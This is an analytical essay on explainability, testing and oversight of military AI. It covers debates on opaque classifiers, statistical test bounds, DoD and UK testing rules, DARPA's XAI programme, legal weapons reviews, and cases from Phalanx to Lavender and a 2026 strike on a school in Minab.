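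For opaque systems, Wood compares the operator to the handler of a combat assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it is likely to misbehave, and is responsible if it does. An animal psychologist might know more about dogs in general but be worse at predicting this one. Wood can distinguish at least six ways his own dog sniffs. He could describe them all in writing, but a stranger who read that one was "faster and more frantic" wouldn't know what it was faster than. By this reasoning, the drone's operator would gain more from months of practice with its classifier than from a reason given with each label.

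Wood also does not expect explanations to help before the launch of a weapon that nobody will supervise, because the software could only list what it might encounter and how it might react. That list would be either too long to use or too short to be representative. He worries that explainability could become a "check box", so that commanders hand a system to people who barely know it because it explains itself, but he offers no data on how often that happens. He does want explanations for the engineers who design AI systems and track down their faults.

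*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report by Arthur Holland Michel for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives more weight to understanding. Holland Michel imagines a drone mapping a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is reliable, the people who launch it cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that what matters is whether people can predict what the drone will do *given* what it encounters.

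That reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend heavily on testing. The main way to learn how an opaque classifier will handle a half-hidden lorry in sleet is to try it on something similar. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarise the earlier report's view that judging precisely whether a system will behave in the field as it did in tests depends on understanding the system. They describe measuring that understanding as an open technical problem.

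The comparison with missiles is also weaker than it looks. A commander cannot inspect the seeker, but its designers can, and physics helps them predict what will happen between one test and the next. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that machine-learning components may lack such a physical model. Dogs differ from software too, as Wood accepts. A fault in the classifier is present in every drone that carries it, whereas a dog's bad habit stays with that dog. A software update can also change the classifier overnight, which has no equivalent in dogs. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) takes the opposite position to Wood.

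### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can read, so that the calculation itself shows the reasons for a result. She rejects the choice between an opaque model with good results and one with explanations attached.

Her main argument is that any separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which. In one of her examples, the heat map that shows why a photograph might contain a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for a transverse flute. The drone's map for "tank" could likewise match its map for "lorry", and an operator who saw only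 the first would not know.

Rudin also calls it a myth that accurate models must be opaque. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors, to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict this equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

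Those examples use data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or a cable's inspection record, while a drone's classifier starts from pixels. Rudin says that developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Her case is therefore strongest for software that ranks supply routes or sorts radar tracks by speed and height. Readable rules can still be bad, like the Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, but an engineer may notice the flaw by reading them.

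### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose an army wants to know how often the drone's classifier labels a civilian lorry a tank. Engineers show it n lorries, and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest error rate that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time comes from this equation:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

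The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95 per cent upper bound, meaning that if the true error rate were higher than 3/n, the engineers would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error.

| Error rate the army wants to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

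Showing that a system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if there are no errors, and about 4,700 if there is one. A system that passes could still cause harm. If the army's drones look at 10,000 civilian lorries a month, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean mistaking ten of them for tanks.

Trials are easy to miscount. If the engineers show the classifier 3,000 vehicles but only 300 are lorries, they have ruled out an error rate of 1 in 100 for lorries, not 1 in 1,000. The trials must also be independent. A 3,000-frame video of 30 lorries is closer to 30 trials, which rules out only an error rate of 1 in 10.

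The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If 1 per cent of the lorries stood in snow, the engineers have only 30 snow trials, and the classifier could be wrong about one snowy lorry in ten. To establish 1 in 1,000 separately for every combination of four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain and three ranges, they would need 36 sets of 3,000 clean trials, or 108,000 in all. The Department of Defense says that the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system might meet could easily number in the "billions to trillions". Testers can choose a well-spread sample, but they have to assume that the system also behaves sensibly in conditions between those they tested, which may not be true of an opaque network.

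### What war does to the figure

The calculation holds only if the lorries and tanks in the field resemble those in the trials, and an enemy will try to make them look different. Suppose the classifier mistakes a tank under one kind of netting for a lorry, and that such netting appears in 1 in 10,000 test scenes. A run of 3,000 random trials with tanks would have about a three in four chance of missing this weakness. An enemy who discovered it could put the netting on every tank, and the classifier would then misidentify almost all of them, even though the weakness barely affected its average accuracy in the trials.

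Combat data is also scarce. An army may have a few dozen pictures of an opponent's newest tank and none that show it in smoke. Simulators can produce thousands more, but then the bound applies to performance in the simulator. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists the quality and availability of data among the technical problems of military AI. In an earlier report on data problems, UNIDIR warned that autonomous systems would inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate. That is probably too strong as a claim about every failure, since testers do catch some, but it is a good reason not to assume that a clean test record rules out failures.

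Strictly speaking, the test count also restarts whenever engineers retrain the classifier. They can retest it on 3,000 stored images fairly quickly, but test flights take far longer, which is a problem for a department that wants new AI models in use within 30 days of release. Stored images are also less useful as a test if the developers have seen them, because they can tune the model to pass.

Some systems could keep learning in the field, though this is not yet widespread. The Department of Defense calls test results for such systems a snapshot. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, which may be a poor lesson if it has to cross a ploughed field. Such a system can also forget its training for rare but important situations if it meets mostly ordinary ones.

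The case for relying on test results instead of explanation is strongest where the surroundings are simple and change little, as with a ship's gun that fires at fast objects coming straight towards it over open sea. It is much weaker for a drone that has to tell tanks from lorries near a town.

### How explanations help testers

In the mud example, suppose every tank in the trials stood on mud and every lorry on tarmac. The classifier could pass 3,000 trials by recognising mud. The bound would be correct for scenes like those, but would not apply once a lorry left the road.

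A test engineer who looks at heat maps for a few dozen of the labels might notice that the maps keep highlighting the ground. This would give her a reason to film 50 lorries on mud, though it would not prove anything. If the classifier labels half of them as tanks, 50 trials will have exposed a fault that 3,000 missed. The explanation would have helped her choose which trials to run, but it would not have made the classifier more reliable or counted towards the 3/n figure.

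The Department of Defense describes a similar fault, in which a driverless vehicle stops whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. Its guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what a system senses, how it represents its surroundings and how it reaches a decision. Testers can use the recordings to work out whether a failure comes from the code, the algorithm, the training data or a faulty sensor. The guidebook says this may not be enough for AI components, so testers may still need explainability tools. It also says that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking.

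Like his opponents, Wood thinks explanations speed up the search for faults. A buyer who accepts his whole argument could drop heat maps for operators from the contract but should keep them for test engineers.

### What test and certification bodies ask for

The main American text on the subject is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, meaning trials in realistic conditions before full production or fielding. It applies to AI-enabled systems generally, including decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Testers must use data that the developers never see and that shares nothing with the training data. This test set has to include unfamiliar and faulty inputs and should grow over time. These rules address the problem of developers tuning a model to known images. The manual also provides for model cards, access to the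 supplier's training data and new testing when a fielded system changes.

The manual requires test organisations to evaluate how well people understand a system, even if it performs well. They must assess its interpretability, which the manual defines as how far humans can interpret the model's decisions. They must also assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to react. These clauses are more useful than the explainability clause in Directive 3000.09 because they identify the user and give testers something to measure. However, the manual sets no pass mark, so officials could still accept the risk and field a drone whose operators are bad at predicting its behaviour.

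It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, including the language models now appearing in targeting and planning software, until test procedures for them mature. The developmental guidebook of September 2025, which covers earlier testing, doesn't make up for these exclusions because it is only advisory and excludes decision aids that do not physically act.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which regulates the safety of military aircraft, relies more on performance. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (10 October 2025) asks designers to consider all five of the defence ministry's ethical principles, but it singles out reliability and does not mention explainability. Designers must set performance targets for the conditions of use and demonstrate that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk.

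Yet the authority does not think testing is enough either. It says that testing AI in all foreseeable conditions is "infeasible and is no substitute for appropriate development assurance". Development assurance is evidence about how engineers built the system, such as their hazard analysis, data requirements and choice of training method. For early uses of machine learning, the authority recommends models that stay fixed after training and are used within a defined operational design domain, the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that a system works. It also suggests safety monitors written in conventional software.

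The notice concerns AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety. It would probably not cover a classifier that only labels vehicles for an operator, but it probably would cover one on an armed drone that dives at whatever the classifier labels a tank, because the label then determines the drone's flight path.

A monitor of this kind offers some protection without an explanation or thousands of trials. A short conventional program could block any attack outside an area marked on a map, whatever the classifier reports, and engineers could check that program line by line. The approach works less well for the error that matters most here, an attack on a lorry, because the monitor would have to recognise lorries and would then need a classifier of its own.

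### What a legal weapons review needs

A test result is only part of what lawyers need when they check whether a new weapon can be used lawfully. According to Spazian and colleagues, a review of an autonomous weapon would have to:

- measure how reliably it performs its proposed functions in the proposed surroundings, and identify what could make it fail, including hostile data
- model the ways it could fail and the effects of each
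- establish whether the training and test conditions closely match those of its intended use, and check for harmful bias
- judge whether the people using it could foresee problems or respond to them

The 3/n figure helps measure reliability but not the effects of a failure, which depend on whether the false tank is on an empty track or beside a market. The reviewer needs the history of the data to compare training conditions with real ones. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I sets no maximum error rate, so even a very good figure does not settle the question by itself. Spazian and colleagues concluded that existing test methods for complex autonomous systems would need a significant overhaul before such reviews were possible.

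The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the legal sense of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, if nobody can explain its outcomes. A long record of correctly telling tanks from lorries is surely evidence that it can. But the reviewer approves a weapon for future operations, and without some idea of what the classifier relies on, she has little basis for expecting a record from one place to hold in another.

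A system that learns in use makes her job harder still, because her findings may need regular revision. She would want to know what can change after approval, what triggers a change, what limits the engineers have set and who repeats the tests. Wood leaves such systems out of his argument, but he cites legal research suggesting that learning in the field calls for a stricter review and does not automatically make a weapon unlawful.

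Spazian and colleagues also point out a problem with relying on tests. If a review gives an armed force no specific reason to expect a particular failure, the people who later use the weapon could not reasonably be blamed for ignoring that possibility. A force that never checks which cues its classifier uses may therefore carry less responsibility for errors caused by the mud than one that checks and finds out. This is a reason to make the search for wrong cues a compulsory part of a review instead of leaving it to the test team's discretion.

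### Who would do the testing

An armed force that accepts opaque systems because it can test them needs more testers, but the Pentagon has been cutting back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to reduce its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute. The office had issued the manual on testing AI five months earlier. By law, it must still approve operational test plans for major weapons programmes, but a cheap drone or a software licence may never qualify as one.

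A second order, in November 2025, called for less test oversight, simpler test requirements, and modern test infrastructure. GAO had already sent the Pentagon its draft report, so it did not assess what the order would do.

GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the methods of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed computer models of the product and continually collect user feedback. It found that the policies largely lacked these methods for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

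Involving testers early matters particularly for AI, because they could ask, before anyone signs the contract, for the training data and the right to run the model. It might also save time. GAO's work suggests that tests usually reveal that the original plan was unrealistic, although programme managers often blame the testing for delays.

Better infrastructure could make up for some of the lost staff, since a computer can rerun tests on stored images without much help. People still have to collect images that the developers have not seen, fly the drone in dust and snow, and check whether operators notice when a label is wrong.

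## Did military demand shape explainability research?

Military money gave explainability research its usual name, paid for large user studies and probably sped up the field's growth, but it did not create the field. Most of the field's most cited work appeared before DARPA's programme began, and hospitals, banks and European regulators had their own reasons to want explanations. Procurement requirements probably had less influence than research grants, because armed forces funded the research first and wrote most of the rules later.

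### An Army training game

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation "XAI" to a 2004 paper about a computer game. In that paper, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso describe Full Spectrum Command, which a University of Southern California institute and a games company developed for the US Army. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in urban combat. During the replay, the player can click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the soldier's platoon, such as what its mission is.

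The game could answer questions because its developers had written out every task by hand. An order to clear a building consisted of two smaller tasks, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, and the game logged each one. To answer a question, it looked up the log and filled in a sentence template. It could not explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter first, because the developers had not recorded the reason. The drone's neural network has no such list of tasks.

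Early versions also explained what smaller groups of soldiers were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep players focused on their platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine, which a test engineer would have wanted to see.

The idea of explaining a program's reasoning was older and came partly from medicine. Van Lent and colleagues drew on Mycin, a 1970s diagnosis program, and noted that developers of such systems added explanations because doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. They also drew on Debrief, a 1994 system that explained the decisions of simulated fighter pilots.

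Gunning's 2016 call for proposals lists the 2004 paper among earlier work and uses the same name, so DARPA may well have taken the name from the Army project. DARPA then made the term popular. According to a review by Adadi and Berrada, cited in the 2021 taxonomy, it spread among researchers after DARPA publicised its work. By 2017, IJCAI, a major AI conference, had a workshop called "Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)".

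### What the publication counts can show

The number of papers on explainability rose. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, and found growth in later years. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. Outside computer science, growth was strongest in 2016, 2018 and 2021.

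These dates only partly support the idea that DARPA influenced the growth. The agency issued its call for proposals in August 2016 and the teams started work in May 2017, so the programme's research cannot explain the growth in 2016. It could have contributed to the growth in 2018, but the European Union's data protection regulation also began to apply that year.

Some of the growth may also come from researchers adopting a new label. The 2022 review suggests that its early counts could be low because some terms were not yet in use. Jacovi searched titles and abstracts for words such as "xai" and "explainable ai", along with older terms such as "interpretability". Using DARPA's name for the subject therefore made a paper easier to find, even if its authors would have done the same research anyway.

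Jacovi's collection does not record who funded each paper, so it cannot be used to measure DARPA's share. As a rough illustration, if each of the programme's 12 teams had published 30 papers on explainability by the end of 2022, the total would be 360, or about 7 per cent of the collection. The figure of 30 is invented, and the calculation leaves out people who took up the subject because DARPA had made it respectable. The programme's managers claimed this wider effect in their 2021 retrospective, calling the programme a "catalyst" for research inside and outside it. The claim is plausible, but they were judging their own work.

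### The methods that came first

Jacovi lists the ten computer science papers that explainability researchers in that field cite most. Eight appeared before DARPA's teams started work in May 2017, and the other two that May and June, too early to be results of the programme.

The most cited is *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced a method called LIME in February 2016, six months before DARPA's call. Like the masking method described earlier, LIME makes many changes to an input and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple model that behaves like the original for inputs similar to that one.

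Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a problem very similar to the drone's mud. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to call an animal a wolf if the photograph contained snow. They showed ten of its classifications to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them.

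| Students, out of 27 | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

The sample was small, and the students were more like test engineers than operators. Still, the experiment shows that researchers could use explanations to reveal a model's reliance on a misleading background before DARPA asked anyone to build explanation tools.

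*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), second on Jacovi's list, introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. The paper gives the example of three men who share a profit in dollars equal to the best score any of them gets in a quiz. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they earn $5. Either of the top two could have earned the first $4 alone, so they split it, and the last dollar goes to the man who scored 5. He gets $3, the second man gets $2 and the third gets nothing. For the drone, parts of the image would take the place of the men, and the score for "tank" would take the place of the profit.

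The acknowledgements in these papers suggest that military and civilian research were not neatly separate. The SHAP paper lists funding from the US National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society. The LIME paper lists two awards from the Office of Naval Research, and support from a research centre that DARPA partly sponsored. Both award numbers contain "13", which normally stands for the fiscal year, so the money probably dates from about three years before the call. The navy funds a great deal of general computing research, so the awards do not show that it had asked for explanations.

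*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought findings from social science into explainability research, for example that people usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*. It too had both civilian and military funders, the Australian Research Council and Australia's defence science agency. By then, therefore, military funders outside the United States were also supporting explainability research.

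### Demand from medicine, finance and law

Explanations are useful to anyone who has to answer for a machine's output. In *Research trends and ethical perspectives on explainable artificial intelligence in emergency medicine*, Fındık analysed 433 publications on that specialty alone. *Explainable artificial intelligence in finance* (2026) links explainability to credit scoring and risk assessment, where regulators expect firms to account for their decisions.

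European law provided another motive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people rights over some automated decisions, and lawyers argued for years about how much explanation it requires. In Jacovi's data, a paper on this "right to explanation" is the third most cited mathematics paper among explainability researchers in that field.

DARPA itself cited civilian demand to justify the programme. Gunning's 2017 slides list the military as one of six areas that need explainable AI, along with transport, security, medicine, finance and law.

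AI companies, by contrast, study explainability to find faults in their own products and to learn whether they can control them, as in the Anthropic and Google studies of models' written reasoning described earlier. Armed forces may find such research useful, but the companies would need it even if they had no military customers.

### What would probably have happened without DARPA

The field would very likely have grown without military demand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: a Systematic Review* (2020) attributes the rise in research mainly to the rapid spread of machine learning, especially deep learning. As more organisations relied on models that nobody could understand, more people would have looked for ways to explain them, though they might have called the subject "interpretable machine learning".

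DARPA probably had more influence on what researchers studied. In an early 2019 interview with TechTalks (*Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*), Gunning said that others were already producing tools to help developers understand their models, and was glad that the programme had focused on end users instead.

DARPA's teams tested about 12,700 people in user studies over four years, while SHAP's developers asked 30 people about one problem and 52 about another to check whether it matched human intuition. Not all of DARPA's studies were good, but without the programme there would probably have been far fewer of them, and fewer psychologists would have been involved.

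The programme also pushed researchers to work on explaining software agents that take actions. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a widely used heat-map method, left reinforcement learning for future work, but DARPA made it one of the programme's two main areas. Without the programme, someone would have studied explanations for such agents eventually, but perhaps later and with less funding.

A better test would compare research groups that won DARPA contracts with groups that narrowly missed out. If both published about as much on explainability afterwards, the programme mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway. A count of funding acknowledgements by year would also help. Without that evidence, any estimate of DARPA's effect is a judgement.

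### Research money came before most of the rules

DARPA issued its call more than three years before the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles and more than six years before "explainable" entered Directive 3000.09, so it cannot have been responding to either. The directive already required readable displays in 2012, but the introduction to the call does not cite it. There, DARPA argues that systems will be less effective if users cannot understand them.

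Gunning had heard this from users. An intelligence analyst told him that software recommended items for her to investigate without giving reasons, but that she had to put her name on any recommendation she passed on and would get the blame if it was wrong. This was a demand for explanation from inside the government, although it was never a clause in a contract.

It is easier to imagine the research shaping the rules than military demand shaping the research, but their shared vocabulary is weak evidence that it did. After years of publicity for DARPA's programme, officials drafting principles had a familiar word for what they wanted. But the resulting clauses mostly require records and general understanding, which do not depend on the methods DARPA's teams developed.

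### A British contract to find weaknesses

The UK Ministry of Defence provides the clearest example of a military buyer commissioning explainability research. *Explainability for Vulnerability Identification in AI systems*, its statement of requirement dated 31 May 2022, sets out a project for the experimentation hub of its new Defence AI Centre, under the ministry's science laboratory. Researchers were to find out whether explanation methods could reveal where a machine-vision system is likely to fail.

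For example, if heat maps and follow-up trials showed that the drone's classifier relied on mud, engineers could write an ordinary software rule that warns the operator or blocks the label whenever the camera shows muddy ground. The ministry wanted rules like this to protect against both hostile and accidental inputs.

The requirement was detailed for early research:

- The supplier had to study at least one algorithm that detects objects and one that divides an image into regions.
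- At least some of the work had to use physical sensors and a commercially available robot, because the ministry was particularly interested in explanations produced in real time.
- About 15 per cent of the research was to be a survey of existing methods, and 85 per cent applied work.
- The analysis needed precise measures and suitable controls.
- The final report, due by the end of March 2023, had to cover approaches that failed as well as those that worked.

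The ministry also asked for working code, but only as a proof of concept without formal testing, not as a safety feature ready for a fielded drone.

The ministry required all the research to appear in open-access, peer-reviewed journals and conferences because it wanted more British academics to work on AI security. Other researchers can then check and reuse the results, but opponents can read them too. The ministry allowed the supplier to work on open-source algorithms, which could reduce that risk because a weakness in a public model reveals less about a military one.

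The ministry's acceptance terms required the documents to be detailed enough for a member of the hub's technical team to understand the scientific progress, and to be written in "simple language that a layman would understand". The Pentagon's directive is less specific about who should understand a weapon.

The contract is evidence that military demand directed research, but not that an explainability rule prompted it. The ministry gives security as the reason, since weak assurance was holding back the use of AI. It published its ethical principles about two weeks after the contract and JSP 936 more than two years after. Some influence is possible, because staff may have known the principles in draft and the hub's objectives already mentioned "trust and transparency". The statement calls explainable AI "a hot research topic for several years", so the ministry was adapting methods from an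 established field to a military problem.

### DARPA's later programmes and the route to fielding

DARPA's other work on trustworthy AI has focused more on assurance, testing and teamwork between people and machines. Assured Autonomy, which was already under way when Gunning mentioned it in the 2019 interview, aimed to keep a system's behaviour within set limits. An engineer can sometimes do this without explaining each decision.

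Another programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning, aimed to build systems that can predict how well they will perform a task under current conditions. In *How to Trust AI on the Battlefield*, Charles River Analytics lists ALPACA, a tool it developed under that programme. A reliable warning that the classifier performs badly in dust could be more useful to the drone's operator than a heat map.

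DARPA then funded work on protecting machine learning from deception. Its In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, studies whether people would delegate hard decisions, such as which casualties to treat first, to an algorithm that shares the priorities of a human they trust. AI Quantified, from 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. These programmes focus less on explaining individual outputs, but their goals do not show that DARPA considered explanation a failure. Assured Autonomy overlapped with the explainability programme, so it was not a replacement.

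It is hard to trace DARPA's explanation tools to fielded equipment. In 2019 Gunning expected later projects to put the most promising ideas into defence applications. In their retrospective two years later, the managers named no fielded system that used them, though classified uses could exist. There may have been few fielded systems to put them in. Gunning said in the interview that autonomous systems trained by deep learning were "not quite out on the field yet", and in its May 2022 summary the U.S. Department of Defense still described systems that learn and act on their own as "on the horizon".

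The programme's software has found a clearer new use in testing. Kitware, an American software company, maintains the part of the XAI Toolkit that makes heat maps, and has adapted it for a Pentagon project that builds shared tools for evaluating AI. Test engineers can use it even if operators don't see the heat maps.

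## Have the requirements changed oversight of weapons in use?

There is no public case in which an explainability requirement delayed, altered or stopped a weapon, or helped an inquiry find out what went wrong. Secrecy may hide some cases, because the Pentagon does not discuss its reviews of particular weapons and very few contracts are public. But outsiders have had plenty to examine, including automated guns that have been in service for decades, drones that guide themselves in Ukraine, and an American strike that killed more than 100 children at a school in Iran.

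### How the senior review works

If the drone over the road carried a warhead and chose its own targets, Directive 3000.09 would require senior officials to approve it twice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment would replace the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes the department's lawyers, AI office and test director advises these officials.

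The office developing the drone first has to decide whether it needs this review. The 2023 revision added a flow chart to help, and experts told Breaking Defense that the changes had turned a vague process into one that an office could follow. One of them, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". If he is right, the clearer procedure may bring autonomous weapons into service sooner.

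Human Rights Watch notes that a weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Adding lorries to the drone's list of targets would surely count as a substantial change, but retraining its classifier on a few hundred more pictures of tanks might not.

Very little is public about how officials have used the review. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that it had not yet required a senior review of any weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior Pentagon expert as saying that August that the department had started the new process, but that the details were "not unclassified". A spokesperson then declined to discuss any particular weapon. That November,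 *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the Pentagon would not say whether it was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. There is still no public list or count of the weapons that officials have approved, rejected or excused from review.

The 2019 statement could mean that nobody in the department was building such weapons, or that project offices had kept their designs within the exempt categories. A review that CSIS called "incredibly rigorous" might well have deterred some offices. In that case the directive did influence weapons, but not through its explainability clause, which did not exist before 2023.

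### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Three laws now give Congress some view of this process. Under the defence act for 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, describe the change and give reasons for it. If the rewrite the White House ordered in June drops the explainability clause, the department will have to explain why. The act for 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress whenever it waives a review for urgent military need.

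The committees should therefore know more than the public does about which weapons have passed. But the Congressional Research Service describes no duty to report how well commanders or operators understand those weapons. The annual report's coverage also depends on how the department classifies its weapons. The report would probably leave out a drone that the department calls semi-autonomous and a targeting program at a headquarters, even if staff rely on them heavily.

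### Phalanx and its readable rules

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has protected warships from missiles since 1980. In automatic mode, its computer measures the range, speed and course of each nearby object. The gun fires at any object that is approaching, is able to hit the ship, and is moving at a speed within limits that the crew can change. An engineer can read these rules and repeat them on recorded radar data, so Phalanx is interpretable in the strict sense. Its designers in the 1970s had little choice but to write the rules by hand, so its interpretability did not result from a policy on explainability.

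Readable rules do not prevent accidents. In 1996, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. Phalanx does not check whether an aircraft is friendly, so once the officer gave the order, the A-6 could pass the gun's tests for what to fire at, just as the practice target could. Investigators could work this out from the gun's known rules and the timing of the order.

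The directive exempts supervised defences from senior review, and the exemption appears to cover Phalanx. Human Rights Watch criticises much of the directive but accepts that such an exemption may be legitimate. The Navy could presumably satisfy the explainability clause with the manuals it already had.

### Drones that guide themselves

Many newer drones use machine vision for the last part of an attack, because jamming often cuts the radio link to the pilot. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and the software then looks for the same pattern in each new frame and steers the drone towards it, even after the link fails. More advanced drones can also recognise types of target and choose between them.

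Tan describes several drones between these two points. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators chose groups of targets on Russian airfields. Their drones could adjust course after losing the signal, pick out and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. American, British and NATO policies do not bind either country's production, and there is no public sign that an explainability rule influenced any of these designs.

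An earlier case shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards what a drone did. In 2021 a UN report described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but its manufacturer disputes this. To settle the question, an investigator would want to know when the link failed, what the operator last ordered, which mode the software was in, and what the software recorded between the link failure and the impact.

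An attack drone usually destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it would have to send those records home first. Over a radio link that carries 50 kilobits a second, a 200-kilobyte frame would take 32 seconds to send, which is too long in a final dive. A 20-kilobyte crop around the target would take about three seconds, and the scores and software version almost no time. If jamming has already cut the link, nothing gets through. A buyer can therefore require a last picture and the operator's command from before the link fails, but can't expect a full record of every attack.

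The American purchases closest to these drones came from Replicator, which the Pentagon launched in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, said Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later chose models including the Switchblade 600 and a version of Anduril's Altius 600. According to Tan, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link to the operator, but the operator flew them until the final dive. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack.

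If forces use a drone only in this way, it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if its software could do more. Because the classification depends partly on procedure, an investigator would need a record of the settings and orders in force that day, as well as the design documents. No public document shows how any Replicator supplier met the explainability clause. Tan found no report that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

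### Israel's target lists

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that reportedly helped the Israeli military choose people to attack in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000. The military had reportedly checked a sample and found errors in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

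The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants. It calls the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the officers are anonymous and the military has not released its sample or its records of the checks.

If the officers' figures are right, a list of 37,000 names would contain about 3,700 mistakes, and confirming that a target was a man would catch very few of them. An officer with 20 seconds could perhaps read one reason for a rating, but could not check whether it was true. A better explanation would help only if commanders also allowed time to check it.

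### Maven and the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. American staff had put the site on a target list with the help of Maven, the Palantir software that NATO also bought. Maven would not have needed a senior review because it is decision-support software.

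The fullest account of the cause, summarised by Torpey, comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. They said American databases had listed the compound as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years. Satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows playground markings and a football pitch. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

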